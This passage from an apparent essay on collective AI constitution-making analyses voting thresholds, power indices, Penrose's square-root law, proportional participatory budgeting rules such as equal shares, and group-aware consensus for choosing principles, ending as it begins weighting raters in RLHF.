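A higher threshold also protects the existing text, even if it is poor. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, work out when this is worthwhile. If people who dislike a typical change lose *g* times as much as its supporters gain, the threshold with the highest total expected benefit is g/(g + 1) of the votes, or half when *g* is 1 and two thirds when *g* is 2. A threshold of 14 out of 20 therefore suits a developer who thinks an unwelcome change hurts its opponents about twice as much as a welcome one helps its supporters. That assumption may be reasonable for a document that many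 people already rely on, but it is harder to defend for a first draft.

### Why groups vote as blocs

On the panel with square-root seats, A has seven members. If they split five to two against a proposal, A contributes a net three votes against it, but if they all follow the majority of their group, A contributes seven. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, prove that under fairly general conditions, voting as a bloc is a group's best strategy whatever the other groups do. All but two US states award their presidential electors as a bloc to the statewide winner. Colorado voted in 2004 on dividing its electors in proportion to the popular vote, and only 34.1 percent approved.

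Kikuchi and Koriyama also prove that if no group has half the total weight, bloc voting by everyone is a prisoner's dilemma. Some other arrangement would leave every group better off on average, but no group gains by being the first to give up bloc voting. A's seven seats are few enough for this result to apply. With 11 seats, A gets its way every time, so it has no reason to agree to anything else.

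A developer can avoid the dilemma more easily than American states can, because it writes the panel's rules. It can draw members by lot from each group and have them vote in secret, which makes a bloc hard to organise. If A's 11 members then split as their region does, about three would support the proposed rule on criticising religious leaders, and A's size would no longer decide the vote. Blocs are more likely when governments, churches or companies choose the delegates and can replace them.

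### Counting decisive cases

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) defines a group's Banzhaf index, a measure of its power, as the proportion of the other groups' possible votes for which its own vote changes the result. With five groups voting as blocs, the other four can vote in 16 ways, so the fifth group's index is the share of those 16 in which its vote changes the result.

On the square-root panel (7, 5, 3, 3 and 2 seats, with 11 votes to win), E's two votes change the result only when the other groups in favour already have 9 or 10. This happens in two of the 16 ways the other four groups can vote, when A votes yes with C alone or with D alone. The same count gives 10 cases for A, 6 for B, and 4 each for C and D. Out of the total of 26, the groups have 38, 23, 15, 15 and 8 percent of the power, fairly close to their shares of the seats.

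The table shows the number of cases, out of 16, in which each group is decisive.

| Panel | Votes to win | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt (12, 5, 2, 1, 0) | 11 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë (11, 5, 2, 1, 1) | 11 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë (11, 5, 2, 1, 1) | 14 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adams (9, 5, 3, 2, 1) | 11 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One base seat (8, 5, 3, 2, 2) | 11 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
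| Square roots (7, 5, 3, 3, 2) | 11 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Square roots (7, 5, 3, 3, 2) | 12 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Square roots (7, 5, 3, 3, 2) | 13 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On the Adams panel, B's five seats give it no more influence than D's two. A has nine votes and needs two more to win, which B, C or D can each supply alone. The other four groups can win without A only if they all agree. B would have good reason to complain about this panel, even though it has exactly its proportional share of seats.

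The Sainte-Laguë panel with a threshold of 14 gives the groups 52, 24, 14, 5 and 5 percent of the power, within two and a half percentage points of their shares of the population. This close match is partly luck, because a small change in the threshold can shift power between groups. On the square-root panel, raising the threshold from 11 to 12 makes E as powerful as C and D, and raising it to 13 undoes this. A developer should run the count for every threshold it is considering, which takes a few minutes for five groups.

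Researchers who proposed square-root weights for the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, paid close attention to the threshold. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* reports that most suggested thresholds were between 60 and 74 percent. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* describes a search for the threshold at which each state's power is practically equal to its weight. According to *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011), that threshold is roughly 1/2 + 1/√(πM) for a union of *M* states, or 61 percent for 27 states. The formula is not much use for five groups. It gives a threshold of 15 votes out of 20, but on the square-root panel a threshold of 13 brings each group's power closer to its share of the seats.

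The main alternative to Banzhaf's index is the Shapley–Shubik index. As *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains, it counts how often each voter turns a coalition from losing to winning, across every order in which the voters could join. On the square-root panel it gives 40, 23, 15, 15 and 7 percent, so the choice of index makes little difference here.

Neither index accounts for what the groups want. Most people in A oppose the rule on religious leaders and most people in every other group support it, so with bloc voting the square-root panel would pass the rule by 13 votes to 7. If A often disagreed with all the other groups, it would usually lose, although it has the highest score on both indices.

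### Penrose's square-root law

The Banzhaf index measures a group's power, but a large group's power is spread over more people. In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a rule for the United Nations General Assembly that would make every person equally powerful, according to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*. A person's power is the chance that their vote decides their group's position, multiplied by the chance that their group decides the result.

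Suppose a group with an odd number of members decides its position by majority vote. One member's vote is decisive only if the others split evenly. Penrose assumed that the others vote independently, each with an equal chance of yes or no. In a group of three, the other two split evenly half the time. In a group of five, the other four split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5 percent. The chance is 8 percent in a group of 101 and 0.8 percent in a group of 10,001, so a member of a group about 100 times larger has a tenth of the chance of casting the decisive vote.

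In a large group of n people, the chance that one person's vote is decisive is close to √(2/(πn)). It falls as 1/√n because the typical gap between yes and no votes grows as √n, and an exact tie is one of about √n gaps that are similarly likely. To give people in different groups equal power, each group's power must therefore be proportional to √n, so a group with four times as many people should be decisive twice as often.

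The law applies to power, and the mathematician Werner Kirsch has pointed out that this does not settle the voting weights. On the square-root panel with 11 votes to win, a person in D still has 1.3 times as much power as a person in C or E, because seats are whole numbers and power is not exactly proportional to them. Power is far less equal on the Sainte-Laguë panel with a threshold of 14, where a person in A has four times as much power as a person in D. A has 7.6 times as many people as D, so a person in D is 2.75 times as likely as a person in A to decide their group's position, but A is 11 times as likely as D to decide the panel's vote.

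Kirsch (2006) stresses in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* that all this depends on the assumption that voters are independent. Gelman and colleagues tested that assumption. If each vote were an independent coin toss, elections would be much closer in large places than in small ones, because the percentage margin would fall as n to the power −0.5, where n is the number of voters. In state results for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. Results for Congress, state legislatures and European parliaments also fitted a power closer to 0 than to −0.5.

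Gelman and colleagues then removed the national swing from each year's results and shuffled congressional districts at random between states. In the shuffled data the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's assumption implies. The law fails in real elections because a scandal or a recession moves millions of voters in the same direction. A voter's chance of being decisive then falls nearly as fast as 1/n, and Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair. Their argument requires that no single group dominates, so it doesn't apply to the five-group example, where A has 53 percent.

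### Weights that maximise total satisfaction

Unlike Penrose, Barberà and Jackson look for the weights that maximize the average number of people who get the result they want. Suppose that when a group's representative votes yes, on average 62 percent of the group agrees and 38 percent does not. A yes result then satisfies more members than it disappoints, and the difference is 24 percent of the group. The best weight for the group is this percentage times its population.

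The best weights therefore depend on how united the groups are. Barberà and Jackson model each group as a set of equal-sized blocks, such as farmers or union members, whose members always agree with each other but not necessarily with other blocks. If every group has the same number of blocks, large groups are as united as small ones, and the best weights are proportional to population. If blocks are the same size in every group, a large group contains more of them, and their opinions partly cancel out. The best weights then grow roughly with the square root of population.

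In one of their examples, two countries have one voter each and a third has three, and all five voters decide independently. Proportional weights of 1, 1 and 3 let the third country decide everything, so two of its voters can override its third voter and both other countries. Giving each country one vote instead raises total expected satisfaction from 1.5 to 1.75, where each voter counts as plus one if the decision matches their vote and minus one if it doesn't.

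Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, extends the case for proportional weights. He assumes that there are many groups, with opinions correlated within groups and independent between them. Expected satisfaction then rises steadily as weights get closer to proportional. He measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the list of weights and the list of populations. His formulas also give the chance that a panel goes against the majority of the population. If each group's panel members split in the same proportions as their group, the chance is about 2 percent for the Sainte-Laguë panel, 10 percent for the square-root panel and 23 percent for equal shares. These figures are rough because the formulas assume many groups and here there are only five. Bloc voting would make all three panels less reliable when there are many groups.

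Maximising total satisfaction can leave some people with no influence. With exactly proportional weights, bloc voting and a simple majority, A decides everything. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that their rule can treat people in different countries very unequally. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a reason other than total satisfaction, such as equal power or protecting persistent minorities.

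### How united groups are about AI

Ratings of AI output suggest that demographic groups are not very united. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety*, had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity judge how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. They divided agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. For groups defined by age and ethnicity, the ratios ranged from 0.83 for East Asian and Latinx raters aged 44 or over to 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen man was 0.55.

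Studies of text give similar results. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) finds that raters in a chatbot safety dataset agreed little and that their ratings were only weakly linked to demographics, although age predicts ratings of toxic comments well. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026), gender, education and cultural region were the most consistent predictors of which values people wanted, but the effects were mostly small. People with graduate degrees were somewhat more likely to ask for truthfulness and less likely to ask for politeness.

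This does not justify using Penrose's square-root law, which assumes that voters are independent, because in a large group even a slight tendency to vote alike makes the law fail. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the yes share would nearly always be within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. Real yes shares vary much more than that from one question to the next. In Collective Constitutional AI, statements received 34 votes on average, so coin-tossing would have produced a typical gap of 14 percentage points between agreement and disagreement. The actual median gap was 75 points.

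For groups the size of countries, then, proportional weights rest on the more realistic assumption. The models behind both sets of weights also assume that groups form their opinions separately. That is doubtful here, because most people in OpenAI's survey agreed with most of its Model Spec. On divisive questions, the best weights depend on whether large groups are as united as small ones. The studies of raters do not settle this, because Rastogi and colleagues recruited about the same number of people from each group.

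A developer could use its own panel's past votes to estimate how strongly members of a group tend to vote together. Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025), in *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, adapt a model of magnets in which each person is pulled towards the average opinion of their group. They estimate the strength of this pull, which is 0 if people are independent, from the size of the group's majorities over many votes. Below a strength of 1, typical majorities still grow with the square root of the group's size, so square-root weights remain sensible, but above 1 they grow in proportion to its size. A drawback of setting weights this way is that a group gains influence by looking united, so its leaders have a reason to discourage dissent.

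### Panels that deliberate

Counting votes misses much of what happens when a panel discusses a text before adopting it. A member with one seat can persuade the rest, and a decisive vote may never need to be used. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) measured influence in discussions between AI representatives. Each agent interviewed a person, then argued for that person's views in a group of five while another model drafted the policy.

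The researchers first had agents for simulated people write rules for large teams of AI agents, a task close to writing a value specification. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 percent of the time, but also in another group's policy 69 percent of the time. To create conflict, the researchers changed the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, such as detecting deepfakes and punishing the people who post them.

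The study measured influence by the overlap between the budget a person wanted and the one the group adopted, where 100 points means the two are identical. In about 6,000 discussions between agents running on Google's Gemini models, people's preferred budgets overlapped by 75.0 points with their own group's result and by 68.8 with the results of other groups. Having a representative in the discussion therefore raised the overlap by 6.2 points on average. The table shows how much a person could gain through their agent's instructions or its place in the speaking order. The first two figures in the table extend the average effect across the full range of instructions.

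| Difference between agents | Gain in overlap, in points |
|---|---|
| Told to write 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Told to be as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible | 3.1 |
| Told to state the person's preferences in numbers | 2.5 |
| Told to exaggerate those numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |

Telling an agent to write at length had more than half as much effect on the outcome as having an agent at all. Whether the agent used logical arguments or personal stories made no significant difference. In a separate experiment with models from several companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large the least. Stating preferences accurately also worked significantly better than exaggerating them.

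Anthis and colleagues then had 746 Americans each try three processes. In one they joined a discussion with four AI agents, in another an agent represented them, and in the third a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Being represented by an agent therefore closed only about half of the gap between the single system and direct participation, though it closed 68 percent on a longer satisfaction questionnaire. It closed 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

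These ratings do not show that the process was fair. Participants could see whether their agent spoke up for them, but not how much more influence a wordier agent would have had. People with less cooperative agents also liked being represented more, relative to taking part themselves, so participants have two reasons to ask for a stubborn agent. If everyone did, the advantage might disappear and the discussion would probably get worse. Some participants already felt their agent had given in too easily, and one described it as "steamrolled". Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

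The experiments involved no discussions among several people, and participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked whether they would prefer an agent to a discussion with other humans. Each person also had exactly one agent, so the results do not show how influence grows when one group has 11 seats and another has two. On human panels, status and gender strongly affect who speaks. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they have not tested this. On a human panel, a developer could guarantee C's two members a set amount of speaking time.

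Their measure of influence would also work for a real panel. Before the discussion, the developer would ask the panel members, and some other people from each group, what they want the specification to contain. Afterwards it would compare the answers with the final text. If the text is no closer to what C's members wanted than it would have been without them, C's seats have given C no influence.

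## Choosing principles by proportional participatory budgeting

A developer can also skip the panel and let people vote on the principles directly. Several groups can support the same principle, so the developer needs a rule that gives every group a fair share of the document without assigning principles to groups beforehand.

Cities have a similar problem in participatory budgeting, where residents propose public projects, each with a cost, and vote on which ones to fund from a fixed budget. In a constitution, the projects would be principles. The budget could be ten principles, each counting equally, or a thousand words, with longer principles using more of the budget. Voters usually use approval ballots, marking every proposal they support.

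In participatory budgeting, most cities fund the proposals with the most votes until the money runs out. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, describe a fictional city of four districts where people vote only for projects in their own district. The most populous district's projects each get more votes than any other district's, so that district gets the entire budget and the 280,000 people in the other three get nothing.

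Many cities divide the money among districts before the vote, much as a developer might give each stakeholder group a fixed number of slots for principles. But a project on the boundary between two districts can receive votes from only one of them, and parents or cyclists across the city cannot pool their votes. A principle with some support in every religion would have the same difficulty if each religion had its own slots.

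No developer appears to have chosen an AI constitution by a proportional budgeting rule. The closest system, from Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's *Generative Social Choice* (2025), produces a short list of statements to represent a population's opinions within a word limit. A language model drafts a statement and predicts who would agree with it. If those people's share of the word limit covers the statement's length, the statement joins the list, and the process repeats with the people not yet represented. On drug reviews and a Polis discussion of city improvements, the system did better than four simpler approaches on satisfaction and proportionality. An earlier version, from a 2023 paper also called *Generative Social Choice*, used input from hundreds of Americans to produce five statements on how far chatbots should personalise their answers. These lists can include statements that contradict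 each other because they describe what people think, whereas a constitution has to tell a model what to do.

### How equal shares works

The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on proposals they support. (Its inventors first called it Rule X, as *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) notes.) With ten slots and 100 voters, everyone starts with a tenth of a slot. The count then goes as follows:

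1. Add up what each principle's supporters have left, and drop any principle they cannot afford together.
2. Split the cost of each remaining principle equally among its supporters. Anyone who cannot pay an equal part pays all they have left, and the other supporters cover the difference equally.
3. Choose the principle for which the highest individual payment is lowest, and collect the payments.
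4. Repeat until no principle's supporters can afford it.

Selecting a principle that all 100 voters support uses a hundredth of a slot from each voter's budget, while one with 20 supporters uses a twentieth from each supporter's budget. The method therefore selects widely supported principles first.

The method also works when voters score proposals. If voter *i* has bᵢ left and gives principle *c* a score of uᵢ(c), step 2 finds the number ρ for which

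Σ min(bᵢ, ρ · uᵢ(c)) = cost(c)

and step 3 chooses the principle with the smallest ρ. On an approval ballot every score is 1 or 0. Otherwise, people pay in proportion to their scores. In an example from Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, a project costs 2 and its two supporters score it 2 and 1, so they pay 4/3 and 2/3.

### Ten slots and five groups

Suppose 100 voters are drawn from the five groups in proportion to population, with 53 from A, 25 from B, 12 from C, 7 from D and 3 from E. Each group has a long list of principles that all its members approve of and nobody else does. If the ten most approved principles win, all ten come from A's list.

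Under the method of equal shares, A's voters have 5.3 slots, which is enough to choose five principles. B's voters have 2.5 and choose two, and C's have 1.2 and choose one. D's voters have 0.7 and E's have 0.3, so neither group can choose any. Two slots stay empty.

A developer may not mind leaving part of the budget unspent. Peters and colleagues point out that the remaining proposals may all have too little support to justify their cost, and a constitution of eight principles is not obviously worse than one of ten. If the developer wants all ten, it can spend the leftover money in several ways, which can give very different results.

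One way to fill the slots is to raise every voter's budget equally until none are left. At 0.113 of a slot per voter, A has enough for a sixth principle, and at 0.12, B has enough for a third. The result is the same as under the d'Hondt method, because raising the budget per voter is equivalent to lowering the common divisor, which is the number of voters needed for each principle. At 0.12, the divisor is 8.33.

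Peters and colleagues suggest another way, which treats every voter as liking every principle very slightly. A principle's supporters pay everything they have left, everyone else splits the shortfall, and the principle that costs non-supporters least wins. D's voters still have 0.7 of a slot, so the other 93 voters need to pay only about 0.003 of a slot each, and D gets the ninth principle. The tenth takes all the remaining money. It goes to E, because its three voters have by far the most left per person and would otherwise have to spend it on another group's principle. The Adams method gives the same result.

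| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Most approved | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares, leftovers unspent | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares, budgets raised | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares, non-supporters cover the shortfall | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

What looks like a technicality therefore decides whether D and E get any principles. The developer should settle it before the vote.

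Participatory budgeting has an advantage over fixed slots when groups agree on a principle. If D and E both support one, their ten voters' combined budget is exactly enough to buy it without an increase. Raising budgets to fill the last slot then gives A a sixth principle, and B stays at two.

A small group can also lose its own principle because it agrees with the larger groups on others. Suppose all 100 voters support four principles, such as honesty, in addition to their own lists. Each voter spends a total of 0.04 on these four. If the developer then raises budgets until all ten slots are full, A gets four of the other six and B gets two. C's voters support four of the chosen principles, but the one that only they wanted is no longer chosen. They might have kept it by hiding their support for honesty.

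### What a cohesive group can count on

A cohesive group is a set of voters who support the same proposals. Peters and colleagues prove that equal shares gives every cohesive group a guarantee called extended justified representation. If the group's proportional share of the budget could pay for a certain number of principles that all its members support, at least one member will support at least that many principles on the final list.

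B shows why this holds. Its 25 voters start with 0.1 of a slot each, and any principle they all support takes at most 0.04 from each of them. Suppose no one in B has yet contributed to more than one principle, or contributed more than 0.04. Each of them has at least 0.06 left, so together they can fund another principle, and the count must continue. The next choice can't take more than 0.04 from any of them, because a principle that takes no more than that is available. At least one B voter must therefore end up with two principles.

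The same reasoning applies to groups that no one has identified. Voters do not need to know that they belong to a cohesive group, and the developer does not need to list the groups.

The guarantee covers only "at least one member" of a group, because promising the same to every member is impossible even in very small elections. Setting that member aside leaves a slightly smaller group to which the guarantee applies again. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) uses this to derive a lower bound on the group's average. When every principle takes one slot and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of slots, members of a group whose share of the slots covers *k* principles support at least (k − 1)/2 of the chosen ones on average. For A, whose share covers five, the bound is two per person, far fewer than it gets in the example.

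The guarantee can also fail to protect groups whose members agree only in part. In an example from Peters and colleagues, 22 voters choose 11 proposals. Eighteen of the voters have a proportional share of nine slots, which they could fill so that each of them supports five of the chosen proposals. But no proposal has the support of all 18, so they are not a cohesive group, and equal shares gives each of them at most four proposals they support.

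*Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) goes further, giving a fast algorithm that protects partly cohesive groups of this kind. On approval ballots, at least one of the 18 would get five. On scored ballots, at least one member of the group reaches the promised total or would exceed it if one more of the group's own projects were funded. The algorithm may leave part of the budget unspent, and the guarantee holds however the organisers spend the rest. A developer could therefore let voters choose most of a constitution and use the remaining slots for safety rules without breaking the guarantee to any group.

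Checking whether a finished list meets the original guarantee can take an impractical amount of computation, and Skowron adds that the large cohesive groups it protects are rare in practice. A newer version avoids both problems because it is checked one omitted proposal at a time. With 100 voters and ten slots, if 30 people all support a principle that missed the list, at least one of them must support three principles that made it. Skowron extends this version from approval ballots to scored ones. It gives outsiders a practical way to audit a constitution if the developer publishes the ballots.

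### Phragmén's rule and the link to d'Hondt

The Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed a related rule in the 1890s. Voters start with nothing and earn money at the same steady rate. As soon as a proposal's supporters have enough money between them, they buy it and their balances return to zero. In the five-group example, the result is again 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0.

Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016) prove in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* that Phragmén's rule always gives the same allocation as d'Hondt when each group supports only its own list of proposals. The same is true of proportional approval voting. This rule gives each voter one point for the first chosen proposal they support, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, then picks the set of proposals with the most points. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a survey,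 names these two rules and equal shares as the ones that do particularly well on proportionality.

Changing the points changes the apportionment method. Points of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on produce the Sainte-Laguë method, which gives the five groups 5, 3, 1, 1 and 0 principles. With points of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the number of principles a group gets grows roughly with the square root of its size, and the groups get 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Group A then gets four principles, although it is due at least five. Brill and colleagues show that among rules of this type, only the standard points always give each group at least its exact share rounded down.

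Any rule with the cohesive-group guarantee also gives each group at least that much. The guarantee itself does not favour large groups. It accounts for eight of the ten slots in the example, and the bias towards large groups comes from how the developer fills the other two.

Under Phragmén's rule, making the list longer never removes a principle, which is convenient. But the rule lacks the guarantee, and it can leave most of the budget unused. In an example from Peters and colleagues, with words in place of dollars, the limit is 200 words, 100 people support a 200-word section, and one of them also supports a one-word addition. That person accumulates the one word needed for the addition before the whole group accumulates the 200 needed for the section, so the addition goes in and the section no longer fits.

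Equal shares makes the same mistake if voters' satisfaction depends only on how many of their proposals are selected. It avoids the mistake if satisfaction grows with a proposal's cost, as *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) assumes. The 200-word section then gives its supporters far more satisfaction per word of their budget, so equal shares selects it first.

Proportional approval voting can give a group less than its share when projects have unequal costs. Peters and colleagues describe a town with $90,000 to spend, where two thirds of the residents want three projects costing $60,000 altogether and the others want a single expensive one. The majority's share of the money would pay for all three of its projects, but proportional approval voting funds only two of them, along with the expensive one. Principles differ in length as projects differ in cost,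 so a developer who measures principles by length has good reason to prefer the method of equal shares.

### Unequal entitlements

Equal budgets make sense when the voters are a representative sample and each person should count equally. Otherwise, the developer can divide the share of the total budget each group is entitled to among that group's voters. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, where Americans were heavily over-represented, weighting countries by population would give a participant from elsewhere about twelve times an American's budget.

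The same device can produce degressive shares. If each group's entitlement is proportional to the square root of its size, a voter in A starts with 0.07 of a slot and a voter in E with 0.29. The five groups' budgets initially cover 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 principles. Raising all budgets by the same percentage until the slots are full gives 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

The guarantee still holds for a group whose members all have the same budget. For a group with unequal budgets, it covers only what the members could afford if each had the smallest budget among them. For example, if D and E support a principle together, E's larger budgets make the principle easier to buy but do not strengthen the guarantee.

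Unequal budgets also remove one of the method's main advantages, because the developer again has to decide which groups exist, who belongs to each and what share each is owed. Voters could again gain by claiming to belong to a different group.

### Evidence from city votes

Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used equal shares for participatory budgets in 2023, but much of the evidence comes from researchers applying different rules to ballots that other cities had already collected.

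The clearest problem with equal shares is unspent money. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, say that it typically leaves part of the budget unspent, which substantially lowers voters' total satisfaction. They had language models write and refine new rules, then tested them on more than 600 real votes from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The new rules generally produced more satisfaction than existing proportional rules, with about the same fairness. A developer would find such a rule much harder to explain to participants than equal shares, which gives everyone the same amount to spend.

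*Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) modifies the Method of Equal Shares so that supporters can exceed their budgets by a limited amount when this makes the outcome more efficient. The variant performed very well on real votes and keeps guarantees similar to those of the original method.

These results may not apply to constitutions, because city projects vary widely in price, while each principle in a list of slots takes up one slot. In Paris's 16th arrondissement in 2019, for example, voters funded a €560,000 refurbishment with 775 votes and a €3,000 school project with 670.

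Neighbourhoods also compete with each other in city votes, whereas participants in Collective Constitutional AI agreed on most statements. If nearly everyone supports the same principles, the method of equal shares will choose much the same list as a simple count of approvals. It would make a bigger difference for a document about divisive topics, or one with room for provisions that matter mainly to particular groups.

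Incomplete ballots are a more practical obstacle. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI each voted on only a fraction of the statements. If equal shares treated every unseen statement as unsupported, it would penalise statements that few people saw. To avoid this, the developer would have to show everyone a shorter list or predict the missing votes, as Boehmer and colleagues do with a language model.

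### Where principles differ from projects

Chosen principles can conflict with each other, unlike a playground and a library built by the same city. If one principle favours free speech and another forbids offensive content, the model has to decide case by case which matters more. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently of the others and left such trade-offs to the model.

How principles are traded off against each other can matter a great deal. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used lists of principles to predict which of two answers people had preferred. They either had a language model read the whole list and choose an answer, or counted each relevant principle as one vote. The two methods chose the same answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Clearer principles raised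 agreement to 78 percent. A group could win its exact share of the list and still lose most of the cases in which its principles conflict with others.

Principles can also depend on each other, but equal shares assumes that the value of a list is the sum of the values of its items. For example, a principle that requires the model to explain its refusals is worth little unless another principle leads it to refuse.

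Some conflicts between principles are simple enough to write into the voting rules. Skowron's general theory extends equal shares to votes in which certain options cannot win together. The developer could put "the model may criticise religious leaders by name" and "the model may not" on the same ballot and allow only one of them to win. But a list of 75 principles has 2,775 pairs to check, and most conflicts are less direct. For example, honesty and kindness are often compatible but can conflict when a user asks for the model's opinion of a novel they wrote.

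Opposition is a harder problem because approval ballots don't distinguish indifference from strong objection. This matters more for principles than for city projects. People who never use a playground lose little when the city builds it, but a principle can change the answers everyone gets. With ten slots, a tenth of the voters can put a principle into the constitution even if everyone else strongly objects to it.

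*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup et al., 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreement. The payments under equal shares would help assign these labels. A principle that people in every group paid for is probably settled, while one that only D's voters paid for may well be contested. The developer would still have to tell the model how to act on a contested principle.

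Cost is also artificial here, because nothing runs out when a document gets longer, although very long documents may be harder to train on. Measuring cost in words at least helps small groups. In a 1,000-word constitution, each of the 100 voters has ten words, so E's three voters have enough for a 30-word principle, whereas their share of ten slots would be less than one slot. But length is a poor measure of influence, since "Never lie" may constrain a model more than a page about tone. Boehmer and colleagues want a view held by nine people in ten to fill nine tenths of the text, which makes sense in a summary of opinion but less sense in a constitution.

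Vague principles have an advantage under either measure. "Be helpful" offends nobody, so its many supporters each use little of their budget on it, and it goes on the list early. *Generative Social Choice* rejected a design that allowed people's claims to be spread over several statements, because it would produce vague, inoffensive lists. Equal shares spreads claims in the same way. A developer can limit this effect by asking people to vote on specific provisions, or by adopting uncontroversial principles separately and giving everyone a fresh budget for the rest.

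### Group-aware consensus

Collective Constitutional AI ranked statements by a score that takes opposition seriously, called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

Here P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* votes "agree" on statement *s*, and the product runs over all groups. A score of 1 means everyone agrees, and a score of 0 means at least one group has no one who agrees.

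The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the effective threshold at 0.723. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length and density so that training would work and the comparison would be fair, and they acknowledge that other cut-offs were possible.

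With two groups, a statement reaches a score of 0.723 if about 85 percent of each group agrees, or if one group is unanimous and 72.3 percent of the other agrees. In the second case, the score is the same whichever group is unanimous, but overall support differs because one opinion group was nearly twice the size of the other. It would be about 90 percent if the smaller group had the 72.3 percent agreement and 82 percent if the larger group did.

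The number of groups matters much more than their sizes. With five groups, about 94 percent of each would have to agree for a statement to reach 0.723. The proposed rule on criticising religious leaders, which has support of 30, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent in the five groups, scores 0.09. A developer who applied the same threshold to more groups would get a shorter and blander document.

Group-aware consensus protects minorities by letting a small group keep out a statement it dislikes, but it never selects a statement that only that group supports. In the ten-slot example, every principle scores zero because four of the five groups reject it. The score also judges each statement separately, so a group whose favourites all fall just short gets none of them, however many favourites the other groups get. Equal shares protects minorities by giving groups some of what they want, but it doesn't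 let any group block a statement.

Letting groups block principles seems more important for rules that apply to every conversation, since these affect every user. The method of equal shares is better suited to rules that mostly affect the people who ask for them, such as how the model should discuss a particular religion's dietary laws or adapt its answers for blind users. A developer could combine the two by removing any principle that a large majority of some group opposes and then running equal shares on the rest. This would require ballots with a "disagree" option, which Polis already has.

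Huang and colleagues also considered keeping every statement and using the scores to decide how often training draws on each one. Equal shares could also set these frequencies, since Papasotiropoulos and colleagues describe a version that can partly fund projects. D's voters could then put their 0.7 of a slot toward a principle that guides 7 percent of the training comparisons, leaving no slots to allocate afterward.

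## Weighting the people whose judgments train the model

Raters influence a model only through their comparisons of its answers, and the developer can weight those comparisons without rounding. But a group with 40 percent of the training weight may get the answer it prefers 40 percent of the time, or almost never.

### From a comparison to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually begins with a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*. It assumes that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z* with probability

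e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z))

The developer fits the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

Either way, each comparison contributes a loss, a number that is larger the less the model's current preferences match the rater's choice. Training lowers the total loss. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, write the weighted total as

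(1/Z) Σᵢ wᵢ · (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ

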